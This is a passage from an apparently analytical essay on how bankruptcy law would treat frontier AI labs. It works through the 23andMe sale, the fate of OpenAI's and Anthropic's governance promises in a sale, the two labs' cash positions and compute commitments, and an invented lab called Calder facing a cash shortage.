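Walsh's opinion discusses several cases in which other courts made bankrupt sellers comply with outside restrictions, including sellers that weren't nonprofits. In 1984 a New Jersey judge ruled that a bankrupt chemical company had to follow a state environmental cleanup law when it sold property. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that a bankruptcy trustee couldn't sell certificates in a farm cooperative without the consent of the cooperative's board. In 2020 an appeals panel held that Rosa Dairy Farm still needed a regulator's approval for a lease.

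Walsh pointed out that, under the opposite rule, sellers could use bankruptcy to escape laws restricting the sale of firearms, endangered species and human organs. Nothing in the Bankruptcy Code suggests that they should be able to do so.

These decisions are more consistent with *Verity* than they may seem. The attorney general in *Verity* relied on conditions that, according to Robles, no law applied to a public buyer. The dairy regulator and the cooperative could each cite an existing rule about the transfer itself. A government therefore has a stronger position in a bankruptcy sale when it relies on a general law than when it relies on terms it negotiated with one company.

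A Chapter 11 plan may override more legal restrictions than a sale can. Section 1123(a), which lists what a plan must contain, begins by setting aside conflicting nonbankruptcy law. Walsh cites a 1988 case, with facts similar to those of the 1987 case, in which an appeals court relied on those words to require a cooperative to redeem its certificates. Buyers who can't get around a state restriction in a sale may therefore be able to do so through a plan.

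### The sale of 23andMe

23andMe, a for-profit company, tested customers' saliva to tell them about their ancestry and health risks. It had about 13 million customers when it went bankrupt in March 2025, partly because of lawsuits over a 2023 data breach that affected around 7 million people. The company assured customers on its website that they controlled their genetic information, and it promised in earlier versions of its privacy statement not to sell a person's data without explicit consent. But in every version since 2007, it had also warned that a sale of its assets might include personal data, and had promised that the statement would bind the buyer.

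Bankruptcy law has a special procedure for privacy promises. If a company's policy prohibits giving personal data to outsiders, the company can sell the data under section 363(b)(1) only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a judge approves it after an independent ombudsman has been appointed. To approve the sale, the judge must find that no one has shown it would break other laws.

23andMe agreed to have an ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards. He couldn't conclude that a sale would comply with either the company's promises or state law, and recommended asking every customer for express consent.

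Seven bidders took part in the auction, which opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with $256 million, ahead of a $146 million bid from TTAM Research Institute, a new nonprofit funded by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, and her affiliates. TTAM then offered $305 million, and Regeneron declined to raise its bid in a final round on 13 June.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the sale, mostly over privacy. Many settled or stopped opposing it, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still objected. Their laws generally required a genetic testing company to get a customer's separate consent before transferring their genetic data. California's lawyer told the judge, "It has always been a sale of DNA to a third party," according to Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring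 Company* (2025).

23andMe argued that bankruptcy law overrode the state laws if a company's privacy policy allowed the sale. Walsh rejected this. But the company had also restructured the deal so that it would first move the data and the rest of the business into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary's shares to TTAM. Walsh held that the first step needed no consent because the states' laws couldn't sensibly forbid a company to reorganise itself to keep operating, and that the second needed none because those laws didn't regulate who owned a testing company.

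### What persuaded the judge, and what the promises cost

Walsh gave weight to how little would change for customers. TTAM would offer jobs to all staff, keep the same privacy policy and continue to let customers delete their data. It had also agreed not to share personal information with insurers, to set up a privacy board and to pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring. The main creditors were current or former customers whose data the hackers had accessed, and the sale would help pay them.

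As a fallback, the company could give TTAM ownership through a Chapter 11 plan, which wouldn't move the data and so wouldn't require consent. The company estimated this would cost it at least $20 million. TTAM's additional privacy promises also wouldn't apply. Walsh thought if he required consent from every customer, the parties would probably choose the plan, leaving creditors with less money and customers with less protection.

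The promises do not seem to have lowered the price creditors received, because TTAM outbid Regeneron by $49 million. Walsh therefore never had to decide whether to accept a lower bid for stronger promises, which is the choice a judge might face over an AI lab. Requiring customers' consent would have been much costlier. Wojcicki testified that the customers in California and Texas alone equalled about three years of the company's growth, and TTAM might not have paid the full price without them.

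Walsh also declined Richards's recommendation that TTAM promise never to use data against the best interests of the people it came from. Walsh thought this promise would protect customers well, but asked who would decide what it required, who could sue to enforce it and which tribunal would hear disputes. A buyer's promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity would raise the same questions on a much larger scale.

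States that settled got narrower terms. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025) lists a ban on sharing data with certain foreign entities, reports to the state on request, and a requirement that any later buyer of the data adopt TTAM's privacy commitments. An outsider can check whether TTAM has kept to such terms without having to judge what is good for its customers.

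### Objections after the sale

California appealed to stop the deal but delayed it by only a few days. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reported that a district judge refused to block the sale but extended a short pause until 11 July. *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, by Paul, Weiss, a law firm that worked on the deal, reported that the federal appeals court also refused to block the sale and that it closed once the pause ended. That was about two weeks after Walsh approved it.

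In August, California dropped its appeal over the pause (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025). In September, it asked the district judge to undo the sale itself (Geoghegan, *23andMe's Ch. 11 Sale Flouted State Privacy Law, Calif. Says*, 2025). Section 363(m) makes that difficult because it generally protects a good-faith buyer if no court paused the sale before closing.

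The Plan Administration Trust (2026), which is winding up the old company, reported in a July 2026 court filing that 42 governments had claimed at least $100 billion in total over the data breach. They agreed to accept $18 million, or about two cents for every $100, subject to the judge's approval. The settlement did not release TTAM from any claims.

California stayed out of that settlement and sued separately. Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026) reports Walsh's ruling that the company's Chapter 11 plan barred the state from seeking money but not other remedies. That October, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026) announced a settlement, which also needed court approval. If OpenAI Group broke a public promise before going bankrupt, a claim for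 damages might be worth similarly little. An order requiring the company to act could be worth more if it came before the sale.

### What would happen to OpenAI's promises

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and it names OpenAI's subsidiaries without making them parties. Delaware's terms come from a statement that its attorney general did not object to the restructuring. The main commitments listed in Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, such as the nonprofit's exclusive power over the company's directors, assume that the nonprofit still controls the company.

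A buyer of OpenAI Group's assets would ask the judge to confirm that it takes them free of both sets of promises. The states could point to the importance of safety, but in *Verity* even conditions written to bind future owners failed without a law to support them. California has a statute on sales of nonprofit hospitals but apparently no equivalent for AI companies.

The states would also struggle to describe the promises in a way that helped them. If they argued that the promises were attached to the models, a judge might treat them as an interest in property that section 363(f) could remove. If they called the promises only contractual, the buyer would reply that it had never signed the contract.

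OpenAI Group's contract with the Foundation gives the nonprofit's safety committee its approval right. If a judge let OpenAI Group reject that contract under section 365, the Foundation would probably have only a claim for damages, and the loss of the right to stop an unsafe release would be very hard to value.

The attorneys general would do better to bargain before the sale closes, as some states did with TTAM and California did with Prime. Even an appeal that looks weak can worry a buyer's lenders, and a seller short of cash can't wait long. The buyer might therefore agree to fund safety testing and sign a new agreement with the states. But the states would risk the sale failing, and a buyer that knew they feared this could offer very little.

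Specific promises would again be the easiest to enforce. For example, a buyer could agree to test whether each new model could help make biological weapons, give the states the results, and require any later owner to accept the same terms. The judge could include those terms in the sale order so that the states could enforce them. TTAM's promises to the states worked in much the same way.

### What Anthropic would have to rely on

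No charity controls Anthropic, and the company has made no comparable agreement with a state attorney general. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, but Anthropic is a for-profit company, so section 363(d) wouldn't cover its models. Because section 1129(a)(16) mentions trusts as well as corporations, the trustees could make the same argument about it as the OpenAI Foundation, but they would face the same objections. They also couldn't count on an attorney general to defend the trust as a charity.

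Other public powers would still apply to a sale of Anthropic, but each has a narrow purpose. Competition authorities could challenge a purchase by a rival, though the standard waiting period for a bankruptcy sale is only 15 days. The federal government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds. Privacy laws would protect users' conversations, and the Bankruptcy Code lets a judge appoint an independent ombudsman to examine what happened to them. The Code does not provide a similar expert to consider whether the buyer would release a dangerous model.

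A safety law that covered every large AI developer would be more useful, because it would apply to the buyer whatever the sale contract said. On Walsh's reading, a law restricting the transfer of dangerous models would generally bind a bankrupt for-profit lab too. Such a law would have to cover sales of a subsidiary's shares and ownership transfers through a Chapter 11 plan. Otherwise, a lab could avoid it by structuring the deal as 23andMe did.

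## A cash shortage worked through with numbers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to needing a rescue, a forced sale or Chapter 11. Anthropic could meet its contracts for more than two years with no revenue. OpenAI has less time because it still spends far more than it earns, but it probably has at least a year.

### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, so the company had used only about $10 billion since its founding. This fits with Dina's (2026) report, in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, that OpenAI's operating loss last quarter, about $13.5 billion, was larger than Anthropic's over its whole life. Adding the $117 billion from the November share sales gives Anthropic roughly $248 billion, less whatever it has spent since.

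Mowshowitz's other figure, about $800 billion of computing commitments, is now too low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total at $900.9 billion, based on a filing of 10 November. Of that, $70.7 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion because the contracts don't fix an amount.

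Anthropic could cancel only part of this. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of an earlier $895.4 billion total, or 24%, depends on termination rights or on conditions that have not yet been met. Many of those conditions are outside Anthropic's control. For example, $34.9 billion of its deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027, so cancelling would hardly help in the first year.

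Ending the SpaceXAI contracts would be the quickest way to save a large amount. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the first would end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. That would save up to $3.1 billion a month, but Anthropic would lose the computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company's fixed minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total at least $276.2 billion.

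If revenue stopped and the payments due after September 2027 were spread evenly, $248 billion would cover the commitments until early 2029. This estimate excludes wages, but revenue is far from stopping. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, which included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

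Anthropic's borrowing looks small compared with its cash. Before the public offering, Amazon held $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, some of which became shares at the offering. Broadcom's credit for rent is capped at $42 billion. In August, the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic credit line could exceed $10 billion ahead of IPO* described a separate credit line that Anthropic could draw on as needed.

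The main danger is that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its income can fall. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses paying by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

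### OpenAI's cash and commitments

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributes the figures to people familiar with the company's finances. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the operating loss for that quarter at $10.9 billion, while the $13.5 billion that Dina cites includes stock-based pay.

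OpenAI's cash balance and debts aren't public, so any estimate is rough. It raised $122 billion in March. If investors paid all of that in cash and OpenAI used $45 billion of it this year, $77 billion would be left, enough for 23 months at next year's expected rate of cash use. This estimate leaves out any cash OpenAI already had, and it is too high if investors are paying in instalments.

It also depends on revenue tripling next year, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would use up $75 billion in 2027, and the $77 billion would last about a year. There is some reason to doubt the forecast, because in October, Landymore writes, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

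New money has become harder to raise. The unfinished $20 billion funding round would pay for only six months at next year's rate. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, as Dina notes. Meanwhile, the computing plans it presented to investors grew from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI may be able to drop some of these plans. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts actual commitments at $750 billion through 2030, but outsiders can't see the cancellation terms.

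In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's example that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops leading labs from adding computing power. This is reasonable for Anthropic, but OpenAI's recent fundraising makes the argument less reassuring for OpenAI.

### An invented lab

Suppose a lab called Calder has $6 billion in cash. It takes in $2.5 billion a month and spends $4 billion, half of it on computing. It owes $5 billion to a lender whose collateral is everything except the model weights. It also owes suppliers $2 billion in unpaid bills, and it has promised them at least $30 billion more over the life of its computing contracts.

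Calder has a billion ordinary shares. The table gives two versions of its governance structure, with the same economics.

| Holder | Ordinary shares | Anthropic-like version | OpenAI-like version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 100 million | Votes, plus a special share with 50.1% of the general vote | Votes |
| Staff | 150 million | Votes | Votes |
| A cloud supplier | 250 million | No votes until it sells to an outsider | Votes |
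| Outside investors | 300 million | Votes | Votes |
| Final block | 200 million | More outside investors, with votes | The nonprofit, with votes |
| Mission body's special stock | None | Elects four of seven directors | Elects every director |

Calder loses $1.5 billion a month, so its cash runs out in four months. But its loan agreement requires it to hold at least $3 billion, and its cash will fall below that minimum in two months. The lender could then start to enforce its rights while Calder still had nearly $3 billion in the bank.

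The board would have even less time if the cloud suppliers heard of the trouble and demanded a month's computing bill in advance. Calder would have to pay $2 billion at once. Its cash would drop to $4 billion and reach the lender's minimum 20 days later. A merger vote needs 20 days' notice, so the board would have to call the shareholder meeting the day it paid the suppliers.

### Four offers

In this example, a forced sale would bring $4 billion for the model weights and $5 billion for everything else. If Calder abandoned its computing contracts, the suppliers could rent most of the capacity to others but would still lose $6 billion. Including unpaid bills, they would claim $8 billion in total. The sums below exclude taxes, priority wages and professional fees.

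In the first offer, an investment fund would lend Calder $6 billion in four monthly instalments, each conditional on a revenue target, and Calder would repay $6.7 billion after a year. The fund would take the model weights as collateral and could demand early repayment if anyone replaced most of the directors. With the loan, Calder's cash would last eight months instead of four.

The second is a merger in which a rival would pay $14 billion for the whole company and take over the computing contracts. After the $5 billion loan and the $2 billion of unpaid bills, shareholders would get $7 billion, or $7 a share. But if competition review took five months, Calder would need a $4.5 billion loan from the rival to stay above its lender's minimum. If a regulator then blocked the deal, Calder would still owe the rival that money.

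In the third, a technology company will pay $5 billion to license the models and hire 500 of Calder's 800 researchers. Calder signs while it still has $6 billion in cash. If it then closed, it would have $11 billion for its creditors. The lender would get $5 billion and the suppliers $6 billion, or 75 cents on the dollar. Calder would still own the weights, though they would be worth less without the people who built them.

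Finally, Calder could file for Chapter 11 after two months and sell its assets under section 363. It would spend its last $3 billion keeping the models running during a 60-day sale. A buyer with its own computers would pay $9 billion and would not take on Calder's computing contracts.

| Offer | Existing lender | Suppliers | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, if Calder recovers | $5 billion | Paid in full | Keep a company with $6.7 billion more debt |
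| Loan, if Calder fails and its assets fetch $9 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Merger | $5 billion | $2 billion, and the contracts continue | $7 billion |
| Licence-and-hire deal | $5 billion | $6 billion of $8 billion | Nothing |
| Section 363 sale | $5 billion | $4 billion of $8 billion | Nothing |

The existing lender gets its money back in every case, so it has little reason to care which offer wins. But if the fund's loan fails to save Calder, the fund takes the $4 billion from the weights and the suppliers get nothing. In a 363 sale without that loan, the suppliers would have received 50 cents on the dollar.

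Shareholders do better with the loan than with the merger only if Calder is worth more than $20.7 billion a year later, enough to cover $13.7 billion for the two loans and the unpaid bills and still match the $7 billion merger price. They could still get something in a 363 sale if the buyer needed the computing contracts. Suppose the buyer paid the overdue $2 billion to take over the contracts, and another $7 billion in cash. The buyer would still pay $9 billion in total, but the suppliers' $6 billion claim would disappear and shareholders would receive $2 billion.

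In the licence-and-hire deal, the board might try to pay investors before suppliers to avoid lawsuits. If Calder spent $3 billion of the fee buying back shares, the suppliers would get only $3 billion, or about 38 cents on the dollar. They would probably sue to recover the rest, since courts can undo payments that an insolvent company makes to its shareholders.

### Who has to agree

The table assumes that Calder's charter contains only the consent rights already described for each real company.

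| Offer | Anthropic-like version | OpenAI-like version | What is left of the mission body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | The board | The board | Its seats, but using its power to replace the board can trigger a default |
| Merger | The board and, in practice, the founders | The board, a majority of the voting stock and the nonprofit, after notice to the attorneys general | No control; the nonprofit has $1.4 billion and the trust has nothing |
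| Licence-and-hire deal | The board, and the lender if its contract says so | The same | Its seats, at a lab that has lost most of its researchers |
| Section 363 sale | The board to file, then a judge | The same, though the nonprofit may object | Its seats, at a company that holds only the sale proceeds |

The loan looks best for the mission body because it keeps Calder going and leaves the special stock unchanged. The directors could still refuse to release a risky model, but the lab might not survive that decision. Suppose they hold one back after the second instalment and miss the revenue target. Calder has $6 billion in the bank and owes the fund $3 billion. If the fund demands repayment, Calder is left with $3 billion, and the next day's spending breaches the older loan agreement too.

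Only the OpenAI-like version gives the mission body its own veto over the merger. If the 363 sale were the only alternative, using the veto would cost the nonprofit $1.4 billion and the other shareholders $5.6 billion, and the suppliers would lose half of what Calder owed them. The nonprofit might still be right to refuse if it thought the rival would use the models recklessly, but the buyer in the 363 sale could be just as reckless.

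In the Anthropic-like version, the founders could block the merger. They would also receive $700 million from it, compared with nothing for their shares in the licence-and-hire deal or the 363 sale. But the technology company could make up the difference with generous pay packages, and it wouldn't need the founders' votes.

### Changes that might help

Calder would have had more time if it had put $9 billion in a reserve while it was healthy and let the board spend it only with the mission body's consent. Its cash would have lasted ten months instead of four, and stayed above the lender's minimum for eight months instead of two. The merger could then have closed without a loan from the buyer. If Calder had borrowed the reserve at 9%, the rate on Broadcom's notes, and earned 4% on it, the reserve would have cost $450 million a year.

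Dario Amodei has argued for something similar. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. The drawback, he said, is that a lab with too little computing power may lose customers to competitors. A reserve also has a legal weakness, because the money still belongs to Calder and its creditors could claim it in a bankruptcy.

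A charter clause could instead forbid the board from pledging the model weights without the mission body's consent. The fund might then lend only $4 billion, without collateral, and still charge $700 million. That would give Calder less than three extra months instead of four, and Calder would spend another $350 million if the trustees took a week to decide. But if Calder later failed, the fund would have to share the $4 billion raised by selling the weights with the suppliers, who would get about 31 cents on the dollar instead of nothing.

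So the suppliers have a financial reason to support such a clause and could insist on it in their own contracts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has discussed related clauses covering transfers of collateral to creditors. But the clause wouldn't hold in Chapter 11, where a judge can let a new lender take the weights as collateral.

Calder's mission body could also ask the merger partner for a promise that an outside organisation could enforce. Say the rival agrees to run specified safety tests before each release, and at closing pays $300 million to a charity that can sue if the rival skips them. If the rival lowered its price by $800 million, $500 million for the loss of freedom and $300 million to cover the charity payment, shareholders would get $6.20 a share instead of $7. Two extra weeks of negotiation would cost Calder $700 million in cash.

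Fried and Reiter's criticism of mission guardians applies here, since a charity with no money at stake might interpret its role too broadly. Narrow promises reduce that risk. They may also cost less than this example assumes, because the winning bidder for 23andMe made several specific privacy promises and still offered the highest price. Securing the promise would be harder in a 363 sale. If one bidder offered $8.5 billion with the promise and another offered $9 billion without it, choosing the first would cost the suppliers $500 million, and they would probably object.

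A more ambitious idea would make the mission body a secured creditor. Suppose it had lent Calder $2 billion years earlier and taken first claim on the model weights. When the weights sold for $4 billion in the 363 sale, it would receive $2 billion of the proceeds. It could instead bid its claim for the weights, and would then need only $2 billion more in cash to match the buyer's price. A Chapter 11 plan could cancel the mission body's special share without compensation, but could not do the same to its secured claim.

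The suppliers would then get 25 cents on the dollar instead of 50, and any new lender would offer less because someone already had first claim on half the value of the weights. The mission body would also have to lend the money. If Calder simply gave the body a $2 billion claim when the company was near insolvency, creditors could ask a court to cancel the gift. The OpenAI Foundation might be able to afford such a loan, but Anthropic's trust is meant to have no financial interest in the company. Hampson's proposed benefit committee would represent the public purpose in a bankruptcy case without holding a financial interest in the company, but it would have no claim on the weights.

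The last change is to publish the rules for overriding the mission body, as Anthropic has now done with its trust agreement. Fried and Reiter favour an override as a protection for investors. Publishing the rules adds almost nothing to the cost of borrowing and might even lower it, since lenders would know how much power the trustees had.

Suppose that in the Anthropic-like version, holders of 85% of the ordinary voting shares can end the trust. The cloud supplier's 250 million shares have no votes, so there are 750 million voting shares and the threshold is 637.5 million. The staff hold 150 million of these, which leaves everyone else with 600 million, too few to end the trust. The staff can therefore save the trust if they vote together.

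Suppose a rescuer buys the cloud supplier's shares, which gain votes when they change hands. This raises the total to a billion votes and the threshold to 850 million. The rescuer and the other non-staff shareholders together hold exactly 850 million, so they could end the trust without any employee's vote. If the rule were published, the trustees could anticipate this and ask for a separate staff vote while Calder was still financially healthy, but the rescuer could also work out which shares to buy.

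The rule could require a 60-day wait before an override took effect, to give the trustees time to find another rescuer. Calder would spend $3 billion during the wait, and its cash would fall to the lender's minimum on the last day. A rescuer who wanted the trust gone might refuse to pay anything until the wait ended. In the OpenAI-like version, where shareholders can't overrule the nonprofit, adding an override might attract more investors but would weaken the nonprofit.
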